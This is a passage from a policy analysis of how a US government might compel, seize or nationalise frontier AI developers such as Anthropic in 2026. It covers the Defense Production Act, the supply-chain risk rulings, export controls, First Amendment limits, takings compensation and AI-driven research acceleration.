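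OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute. So in a team of 100, the typical respondent would rather have 60 colleagues with agents than 100 without them. The answers don't show that a team with agents could lose 40 people and carry on as before. Respondents were presumably also thinking of the colleagues they could most easily spare, whereas the people who leave after a takeover would more likely be those with the best offers elsewhere.

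Staff leverage depends most on research ideas, and OpenAI's interviewees still put people ahead of AI agents there, but less clearly than before. They credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. They complained about the agents' research judgement, but one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage.

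Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure, which is a reason for caution. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data is weak evidence for that forecast.

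METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

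The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks AI accounts for less of Anthropic's acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to *L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *C*⁰·⁴⁵, where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is compute for experiments. If compute stays the same, labour has to grow about 3.5 times to double the rate of progress. If compute grows in step with labour, each only has to double. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to buy them more compute, and once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's direct share of the acceleration falls below half.

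For a government considering a takeover, this dispute matters less than it might seem, because the government could keep both the agents and the compute after the researchers left. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much their departure would slow progress: about 12% if a fifth of research labour were lost, and about 32% if half were lost. Both losses are smaller than jhallard's scenario implies. But the formula treats all units of labour as interchangeable, while he argues that a few people are worth far more than the rest. It probably gives a fair estimate of the effect of losing ordinary engineers but greatly underestimates the effect of losing the people who choose what to try next.

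Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credits AI with speeding up the laboratory's work. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). An executive's remark is weaker evidence than OpenAI's figures, and it doesn't show whether the laboratory could manage with fewer researchers.

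The figures suggest that engineers have already lost some of their leverage, while the people with the best research judgement have kept most of theirs. Losing a random third of its staff would probably harm a developer less today than in 2024, but losing its 50 best researchers might harm it as much as it would have then.

Automation also means that any interruption sets a developer back further. If rivals now improve twice as fast as before, a developer that loses six months to resignations and reorganisation falls behind by as much progress as rivals used to make in a year. A government that expects research to become fully automated has a reason to wait, since a takeover would then depend much less on the staff's consent. But the executives would no longer need the staff's consent either, and by then they might control systems powerful enough to make a takeover much harder.

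## What a US president can order without Congress

A president trying to take over a developer might not want to wait for full automation, or for Congress to pass a nationalisation law. Under the Constitution, Congress makes the laws and the president carries them out, so an order to a private company normally needs a statute authorising it. When a president acts without one, American courts look to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a Supreme Court case from 1952.

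### The steel seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared a shortage of steel for weapons and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government, so little changed inside the mills. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. He gave the mills back, and the workers went on strike for seven weeks.

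Truman based the seizure on his general powers as chief executive and commander-in-chief, and did not claim that any statute authorised it. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that deciding to take private property to keep it running was a job for Congress. Two laws did let the president take over plants, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions.

Courts now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential orders by what Congress had done about the subject:

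1. If Congress has authorised the order, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the order falls in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on the circumstances.
3. If the order goes against what Congress wants, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". The order survives only if the Constitution gives the president a power that Congress cannot take away.

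Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already set rules for when the government could seize plants, and Truman had not followed them.

If a president ordered the commerce secretary to take over Anthropic, citing only the danger of its models, the government would argue for the second category. Congress has never voted on seizing an AI developer, and a threat from AI might develop faster than Congress could act. Anthropic would argue for the third, because Congress once granted a power to seize property and then let it lapse. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A court could treat the expiry as mere silence from Congress, but Anthropic would very probably win, since Truman lost even in the middle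 of a war, with a strike only hours away.

*Youngstown* protects a company's property better than its government contracts. In February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company argued that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to do so. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that claim in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), though Anthropic won most of its other claims. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic had not shown that the president had clearly exceeded his own constitutional authority.

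One of the two seizure laws from Truman's time is still in force. Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president can order goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and can take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. The law fits Claude badly because Claude is a commercial product. Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for national-security customers, would fit better, but a court would still have to accept that a model is one of the "articles or materials" the law covers, and that an office full of researchers is a "plant, mine, or other facility". The president would also gain possession only of the premises, and Anthropic rents most of its computers from other companies.

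### The Defense Production Act

A president who can cite a statute for authority acts within Jackson's first category. For AI, officials have mostly cited the Defense Production Act (DPA), which now has three parts.

| Part | What the president can do | Possible use on an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | Make a company accept federal contracts and fill them first; allocate materials, services and facilities | Give the Pentagon first claim on a model or on data centres |
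| Title III | Pay for more production through grants, loans and purchases | Fund chip factories or secure data centres |
| Title VII | Demand information from companies | Require reports on training runs and safety tests |

Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) compels companies to supply things. The contracts it covers must be "necessary to promote national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Wilfully refusing a valid order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison for the people responsible. A frontier developer could easily pay the fine, but prison is a serious penalty for its executives.

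President Biden used Title VII in a 2023 order to make AI developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump later repealed the order. A court would probably find this the easiest of the Act's powers to uphold, because the developer only has to answer questions. Title VII also lets the government review foreign takeovers, and lets companies make some agreements with each other for national defence without breaking competition law.

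Presidents interpret "national defense" broadly. They have used the Defense Production Act for goods as different as missiles and baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that the definition keeps expanding and that the Act has become a general tool for intervening in the economy. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, but the Act's use for baby formula supports his point. Most of the companies involved were willing, so judges have rarely had to decide how far a president can use the Act against a company that refuses.

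Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and the Congressional Research Service gave 30 September 2026 as the next expiry date. Reports in September gave a December deadline instead. The government was still using the Act on 8 October, when *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million of Title III money. The powers were probably still in force in early December, but close to expiring. A pending bill would renew them for five years. During a lapse, a president who issued a Title I order would have no more statutory support than Truman had.

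### Five demands under the Act

The day after Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026, law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that whether the law allows this depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the Act's ambiguities could help either side. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic. His approach also applies to demands the Pentagon did not make. The possible demands fall into roughly five kinds, each requiring more of the company than the one before.

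The mildest order would be for faster access to a model the company already sells. If chips were scarce, the government could use Title I of the Defense Production Act to have Anthropic answer the Pentagon's requests to Claude before those of banks and software companies. If Anthropic argued that Congress meant the 1950 Act for tanks and steel, the government would almost certainly win, because the Act covers services as well as goods and officials have used it on many modern products. The government would still have to pay, and the usual contract terms would apply.

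The government could also demand the same model without contractual limits, which is what Hegseth wanted. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on Claude's military use and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. The government could therefore argue that it was asking for the product Anthropic already made, and that a power to compel contracts achieves little if the supplier can forbid lawful uses. Anthropic could reply that Title I covers which orders a company fills first, not the terms of sale. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and the two limits had been in Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon from the start.

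This is the closest of the five. Anthropic has a slightly better case under the current rules. But officials could rewrite them, and the Act itself doesn't mention a supplier's usual terms. A court inclined to defer on national security might well side with the government.

The third demand is a retrained model, for example a version of Claude without the refusals that officials dislike. The government would argue that Anthropic can make one because it already trains special models for national-security customers. It could also cite March 2020, when Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which the company had never sold. But General Motors had already started on the project, and nobody tested the order in court.

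Anthropic would have several good replies. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Making a new version of Claude also takes much more work than a software update, because Anthropic has to train a replacement model. And in recent years the Supreme Court has demanded clear permission from Congress before officials use an old law for something new and very important. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, describe the Pentagon's threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety features. Congress gave no sign in 1950, or since, that it wanted the Act to do that. Anthropic has the stronger case, though it would be weaker if the company already sold a similar version to someone else.

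A demand for the weights would be harder still to justify. The government's best argument is that the Act lets the president allocate "materials", which it defines to include products and some technical information. It could add that copies of Claude already run on systems that serve the Pentagon. But Anthropic sells the use of its models, not the right to keep and alter them. An order to hand over the weights permanently would look much more like requisitioning property than buying a service. Congress ended the requisition power in 1953, so Anthropic would probably win.

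The same allocation power works better on computers. A data centre is a "facility" in the ordinary sense of the word, and a cloud company rents its machines to anyone who pays. The government could make a strong case for ordering Amazon or Google to give a defence project first claim on some of those machines, even if that left Anthropic without enough computing capacity.

Finally, the government might demand to run the company. The company would easily win in court, even if officials argued that a developer is itself a facility they may allocate. Title I doesn't mention appointing managers or directors, and *Youngstown* is about exactly this kind of takeover. Spencer Ackerman's plan to nationalise the developers under the DPA would therefore need Congress to amend the Act first.

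The Pentagon never tested any of this. Lawfare reported that by the Friday of Hegseth's deadline, the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act and chosen to exclude Anthropic.

### The rulings on Anthropic's exclusion

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under both a 2010 law covering the military's national-security systems and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies must challenge exclusions under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March. It won one and lost the other.

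Judge Lin decided the California case on 27 August. She ruled that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no notice or chance to respond, which violates the Fifth. She also found that the company did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a risk. The law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. She read that as referring to covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about the terms of a contract.

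Her account of the evidence damages the government's case. The entire justification was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the designation on social media. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped that argument because Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Officials then said they were worried about sabotaged updates, but the Pentagon decides when to install a new model and tests it first. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed its chief executive to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

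Hegseth had also barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. The government conceded in court that no law allowed this. Judge Lin blocked the ban, Trump's order to federal agencies, and the designation under the 2010 law. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) gives the fullest account of his reasoning, but CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

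The 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk partly as the chance that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. Anthropic argued that these words require bad intent because they appear in a list with "sabotage". The majority relied on dictionary definitions, under which "manipulate" means to control skilfully and "deny" means to decline to allow. On that reading, a company that insists on limits to its product's use can be a supply-chain risk even if it is loyal, open and acting in good faith.

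Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to deal with people who use deception to subvert government systems. She also pointed out that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the department finds unreasonable immediately becomes a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports her with evidence from Congress's discussions of the threats it had in mind.

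The two rulings conflict less over the statutes than they seem to. The 2010 law refers to "an adversary" and the 2018 law to "any person", so a supplier could be a risk under one and not the other. But the rulings conflict directly on the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had acted within it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, while Judge Lin found two violations. Her decision deals more closely with the evidence about motive. Henderson also seems to have the better reading of the 2018 law, because it would be odd for Congress to list ordinary licence terms alongside sabotage. But for now the majority's ruling stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them.

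On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

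Even if the government eventually wins, these laws only let it exclude a supplier, so a president who wants a developer's models can only use them to threaten the developer with exclusion. They are also hard to reconcile with any use of the DPA, and Judge Lin counted Hegseth's earlier threat to use the DPA as evidence that he did not really fear sabotage.

### Emergency powers and export controls

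The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives a president broad control over foreign transactions once he declares an emergency over a threat from abroad. He can then block dealings in any property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Leading AI developers have foreign customers and some foreign shareholders, such as Singapore's sovereign fund, which holds shares in Anthropic. Officials could therefore argue that the act covers almost everything these developers own.

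That argument would probably fail if the aim were control. Blocking a transaction freezes property but doesn't transfer it to the government. The Act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only from the foreigners involved. It also exempts information and informational materials, which judges relied on in 2020 to stop Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act doesn't let a president impose tariffs, which suggests the justices won't read large new powers into it. The Act could work well for a narrower purpose, such as stopping a hostile government's fund from buying shares in a developer.

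During a war or the threat of one, the Communications Act also lets the president take control of wire and radio communication facilities. Officials might try to extend this power to data centres, but Congress was thinking of telephone exchanges and radio stations. The government would also have to pay the owners.

Export controls give the executive more practical power over developers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send technology abroad or show it to foreigners in the United States. The law covers model weights fairly easily, because sending a copy overseas is an export in the ordinary sense. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. In June 2026 Lutnick used the law against Fable 5 and Mythos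 5 by applying it to foreigners who only ask a model questions, and it is much less clear that the law covers them.

Export controls are also hard for companies to challenge in court. The 2018 Act exempts most of the department's decisions from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies, including its rule against arbitrary decisions, which helped Anthropic in California. A developer would have to show that officials had gone beyond the export law or violated the Constitution. It might well succeed against an order as broad as Lutnick's, but it would lose sales while it waited for a ruling.

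Officials can use export controls to stop a developer from supplying foreigners, but not to make it supply the government. Export controls also give them no right to a copy of the model or a say in how the company trains the next one. In June, Anthropic negotiated to get its licence requirement lifted and made commitments in return, most of which the government probably could not have ordered.

### Free speech and AI models

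The First Amendment stops the government from suppressing speech and, in most cases, from forcing people to speak. It could limit all the powers above, including those Congress has clearly granted. Judge Lin's decision for Anthropic in California doesn't settle how much the amendment protects a model. The decision concerned what the company's leaders said about Claude, so she did not have to decide whether Claude itself, or the work of training it, counts as speech.

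Published algorithms have the best claim to First Amendment protection. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the source code of encryption software is speech, because programmers use code to explain ideas to each other. A research paper on how to train a model has an even stronger claim. An order forbidding its publication would be a prior restraint, which courts almost never allow. One exception came in 1979, when a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

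It is harder to say whether the First Amendment protects training choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's decisions about which posts to show as a form of editing, which the First Amendment protects. A developer makes similar decisions when it chooses which questions its model should refuse or how it should discuss politics. But in the same case Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether the protection would apply if a company left such decisions to an AI system. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida also declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

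An order to retrain a model would directly raise the question of whether forcing a developer to change its model is forcing it to speak. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted its engineers to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before any court ruled on that argument. The answer would largely depend on the purpose of the retraining. A developer would have a good case against an order to make its chatbot praise the president. Its case would be weaker if the government wanted a model to steer a drone, because steering a drone doesn't communicate anything.

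Model weights probably have the weakest claim to protection as speech. No person wrote them or can read them, and their main use is to make a computer do something. Courts give the government more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses. A developer that publishes its weights for other researchers to study could still argue that a ban on publishing would restrict speech. A developer that keeps its weights secret could hardly make that argument against an order to give the government a copy. It would do better to argue that the government was taking its property.

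Courts can uphold restrictions on protected speech for national security reasons. In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. Congress had passed that law after long debate and with evidence about a foreign adversary. A president acting alone against an American company would have a harder time defending an order in court.

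### Threats without orders

A president may not need a lawful order if companies believe that one might come. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, as saying that Congress had not passed the DPA to help officials "extort American companies". Her objection is to the threat itself, so it holds whether or not a court would have upheld an order.

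A company can have good reason to give in to a threat even when it expects to win in court. Suppose officials ask it to delay a product, which would cost $100 million, and hint at an order that would cost it $3 billion before a judge lifted it. The company usually can't recover such losses from the government afterwards. Obeying is then cheaper if the company thinks there is more than a one-in-thirty chance that the order will come. (The $3 billion is not far-fetched. Anthropic told the California court that the measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers had asked about them.)

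This arithmetic helps explain why OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the order against Anthropic's models, but not why Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand in February. Threats work best on companies that have no strong objection to what the government wants, and Anthropic cared about its two limits for more than commercial reasons. The threats against it were also partly contradictory. And only 17 days after the company sued, Judge Lin suspended the measures she was considering.

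The law also limits threats. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that officials may not pressure companies into punishing or suppressing someone's speech on the government's behalf. A request to delay a model is harder to challenge, because it may not restrict speech and the company can't easily prove that it was more than a request. Hegseth made Anthropic's lawsuit easier by posting his ban on contractors publicly and declaring it effective immediately, which let Judge Lin treat it as a final decision she could review. A company that complies with the same message in a private phone call has no order to challenge in court.

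## What owners must be paid and what each route costs

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, so even a president or Congress with clear legal authority to take over an AI developer would have to pay its owners. For the largest developers, that could come to more than a year of defence spending. The amount depends on what the government takes and the valuation date a court uses.

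### Seizure and regulation

When the government takes property for itself, it must pay, no matter how small the piece or how good the reason. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that New York had taken a landlord's property by requiring her to allow a cable company's equipment on her roof. She eventually got one dollar, so winning such a case doesn't guarantee a large payment.

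*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) applied the same rule to movable goods. The government had tried to prop up prices by requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year. The Court ruled that this was a taking, even though the growers kept a right to some of the proceeds.

Regulation leaves property with its owner and limits what the owner can do with it. The government usually pays nothing for this, even if the owner loses a lot. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that a rule counts as a taking automatically if it wipes out all the property's economic value. Otherwise, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had stopped the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower on top of it:

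- how much value the owner has lost
- how far the rule upsets expectations on which the owner had reasonably relied when investing
- the character of the government's action, which roughly means how much it resembles a seizure.

The terminal's owner lost, as most owners do under this test. Anthropic would almost certainly have lost too if it had sought compensation for the export controls of June 2026. It missed 18 days of sales, but it kept its models, and the government acquired nothing. A permanent ban on selling its best model would give it a better case, though it could still sell older ones. Controlling developers from outside costs the Treasury very little because shareholders and customers bear the losses.

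### Copying the weights

A government might want only a copy of a model and leave the developer with its own. Musser points out that copyright doesn't protect model weights, because no human wrote them, and that patents cover few of the important improvements, so developers rely on trade-secret law.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data to register its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data when it considered competitors' products. The government had to pay for using data submitted from 1972 to 1978, when the law guaranteed that such data would be kept secret. It owed Monsanto nothing for data submitted earlier or later, because no such guarantee applied.

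If officials copied Claude's weights, they could argue that they had taken nothing, since Anthropic could still run, sell and improve the model. Anthropic would reply that a trade secret is mainly the right to keep others out, and that Monsanto had also kept its own data. Anthropic has the better argument, but *Monsanto* suggests that Congress could get around it by making a licence conditional on handing over the weights, without promising to keep them secret. According to Musser, some scholars think that would also be unconstitutional.

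Courts have hardly begun to apply these rules to AI. xAI argued that a California law requiring developers to describe their training data took its trade secrets. In March a federal judge refused to block the law because the descriptions were too general to reveal any, and xAI appealed.

A law that compels disclosure is more likely to survive in court if it also sets up a way to claim compensation. Musser contrasts *Monsanto*, where the Supreme Court approved a system of arbitration, with a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients but had no such system. A federal appeals court struck down the Massachusetts law. Congress could add arbitration to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would let the Energy Department demand model weights, so that developers would mostly argue about how much they are owed.

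That price would be fairly low, because courts base compensation on what the owner lost, however much the government gained. Suppose agencies would have paid Anthropic $500 million a year for a model that stays competitive for eight months. If they instead copied the model, kept the copy secret and used it only for government work, Anthropic would lose about $330 million in fees.

Publishing the weights would cost Anthropic much more. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If publication halved its sales for two quarters, it would lose $17 billion. It would save about 15% of that on serving customers, going by the first-half costs in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026), so the net loss would be about $14 billion. That is less than 1%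 of what the whole company would cost.

### Whether a levy paid in shares is a tax

Senator Sanders's bill would take half of each AI company in new shares, which Somin, a law professor, calls confiscation. He argues that shares are private property and that, under *Loretto*, taking part of a property is still a taking. Sanders describes the levy as a one-time tax, but Somin thinks the label makes no difference. If it did, the government could take a house and call it a tax payable in houses. Somin adds that Sanders openly wants control of the companies, and control is a large part of ownership.

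The best reply is that courts don't treat even very high taxes as takings. A cash levy of half a company's value would hurt shareholders just as much, and the Takings Clause would probably not stop it. Congress has taxed corporations for the privilege of doing business since 1909. The bill also leaves every existing share with its owner.

Somin still seems to have the better argument because of the raisin case. The Court accepted that the government could have limited raisin sales without paying growers, which would have affected them in much the same way, but held that it could not take the raisins themselves without paying. By the same reasoning, Congress might be able to collect cash from AI companies without compensation, but not shares. Votes and board seats also make the levy look less like a tax, since a government doesn't need them to raise revenue.

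Congress could strengthen the bill by letting companies pay in cash, but a developer could then raise the money by selling shares to private investors, and the government would get no votes. A cash levy might also count as a "direct tax" on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Congress would do better to tax profits.

Collecting the shares first and defending the levy later would be a large risk for the government, because courts usually respond to a taking by ordering payment. Sanders's office values the planned fund at $7 trillion, so compensation could cost about as much as the federal government spends in a year. Somin concedes that President Trump's method of pressing companies into giving up shares is less obviously unconstitutional.

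### The AIG shareholders' case

Shareholders might find it hard to challenge Sanders's levy because of *Starr International v. United States*, the case over the government's stake in the insurer AIG. Starr belonged to AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, according to Insurance Journal's *Court Denies Shareholder Claim Against AIG Bailout Case Led by Starr’s Greenberg* (2017). Starr demanded between $24.5 billion and $35.4 billion, or at least the $18.3 billion that the government made by selling the shares, according to the law firm Mintz (2017).

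Starr claimed an "illegal exaction", meaning that officials had taken property without legal power. The trial judge agreed but awarded no damages. *Starr International Co. v. United States*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, explains that AIG would have gone bankrupt without the government's loan, so its shareholders had lost nothing.

The appeals court dismissed the claim because AIG had issued new shares to the government, which the judges refused to treat as a seizure of existing shares. They ruled that only AIG could have sued. In March 2018, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*. Law & Liberty's *From Kelo to Starr* had objected that the government could now strip shareholders of ownership and control as long as it did not take their shares.

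Sanders's bill would also dilute shareholders while leaving them their shares. Under *Starr*, any suit would probably have to come from the companies themselves, and their boards would want to file it before the government elected any directors. Unlike AIG, a healthy developer could easily show that its owners had lost something.

### Claims of national security

If a government followed Ackerman's plan to pay the developers' owners nothing, it might argue that national security excuses it. The Supreme Court has accepted that argument in some cases, but not when the government took over a business to run it.

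In December 1941, American soldiers in Manila destroyed oil depots before Japanese troops could capture them. The government paid for the fuel it had used, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that it owed nothing for the depots. The government also didn't have to pay when it closed gold mines during the war to free miners and equipment for other work. But when it took over coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike, it had to compensate their owners. One owner, Pewee Coal, received only about $2,200, because the government had returned its mine after a few months and owed only for the losses it had caused.

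By analogy, the government could probably delete a developer's weights without paying if an enemy were about to steal them, and it might also be able to stop a training run during a war without paying. It would have to compensate the owners if it took over the company and ran it, though a short takeover might be cheap.

Congress can also ban a harmful product without paying the people who made it. When Kansas banned beer in the 1880s, it paid its brewers nothing. An outright ban on frontier models might also be legal without compensation, but not if the government kept the models and used them itself.

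### How the valuation date changes the bill

Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price that a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. For Anthropic, a court could start with the share price, but that moves a great deal:

- **18 November:** Anthropic sold shares at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026).
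- **19 November:** The shares opened at $111.50 (The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and closed at $97.17 (Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record*, 2026).
- **1 December:** They traded above $110, up from about $82 a week earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

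At $110 a share, the company is worth about $2.0 trillion. Moving the valuation date by one week in late November would have changed the payment to owners by $500 billion.

The government can also lower the market price before it buys. Suppose officials hint at a takeover and Anthropic's shares fall by 40%, to $66, which values the company at $1.2 trillion. If a court uses the new price, the government saves $800 billion. Courts try to prevent this by ignoring any loss of value that the planned taking caused, a rule the Supreme Court applied in a 1961 case about a power company's easement. Under that rule, the owners would get the full $2.0 trillion.

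The cause of a fall is rarely so clear. If bad news about the whole industry would have cut the share price by 20% anyway, the owners should get $1.6 trillion. Experts for the two sides could easily disagree by hundreds of billions of dollars. When Anthropic was worth $965 billion, PitchBook (2026) estimated that the company's fair value would fall by 70–81% if its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) dropped below 35%.

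A government could also reduce what it must pay by regulating a developer before seizing it. It usually owes nothing for a lawful rule that lowers a company's value, so it could restrict the developer's sales and then pay the reduced price. If the seizure came soon after the rule, a court might conclude that the rule was meant to lower the price. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors about "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

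The shares would hardly fall if investors were sure of getting the earlier price. A 40% drop would mean they expected the government to underpay them, or to damage the company without buying it. A nationalisation law that fixed an early valuation date would therefore protect the share price, and with it the developer's ability to raise money while Congress debated.

OpenAI has no public share price for a court to use. In November it reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), below the $1.5 trillion it first sought (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI secures $11 billion as valuation falls below target*).

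### Seizing only the votes

A government could try to avoid most of the bill by taking control of Anthropic and leaving the wealth with its shareholders. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that the government might seize only the Long-Term Benefit Trust's special share and the founders' share, neither of which has any claim on the company's profits. He thinks it would owe some compensation, because control is worth something, but possibly far less than the company's full valuation.

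*Starr* would help the government here, because ordinary shareholders would keep their shares. The prospectus also warned them that the Trust might act against their financial interests. If a court valued control at 2% of the company, the government would owe about $40 billion. That percentage is within the range economists have found for American companies with two classes of shares.

Porcaro accepts that the approach is novel and that judges might be sceptical. If the price of the ordinary shares collapsed, their owners would argue that the government had in effect taken their shares too. Seizing the founders' share might also trigger the rule that cancels it when too few founders remain in the company that holds it, so Congress would have to override that rule. And a government that used its new votes to give itself the weights for free would face a second claim for compensation, for the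 weights.

### The price of each route

Buying a developer's products is the cheapest route. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If the government spent ten times the combined maximum of those contracts every year, it would pay $8 billion a year, about 1% of a defence budget of roughly $1 trillion.

Building costs more than contracts but much less than ownership. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centres at $50–60 billion, including about $35 billion for his company's equipment. A rough five-year budget for a modest state developer with two gigawatts might look like this:

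- **Data centres and chips:** about $110 billion.
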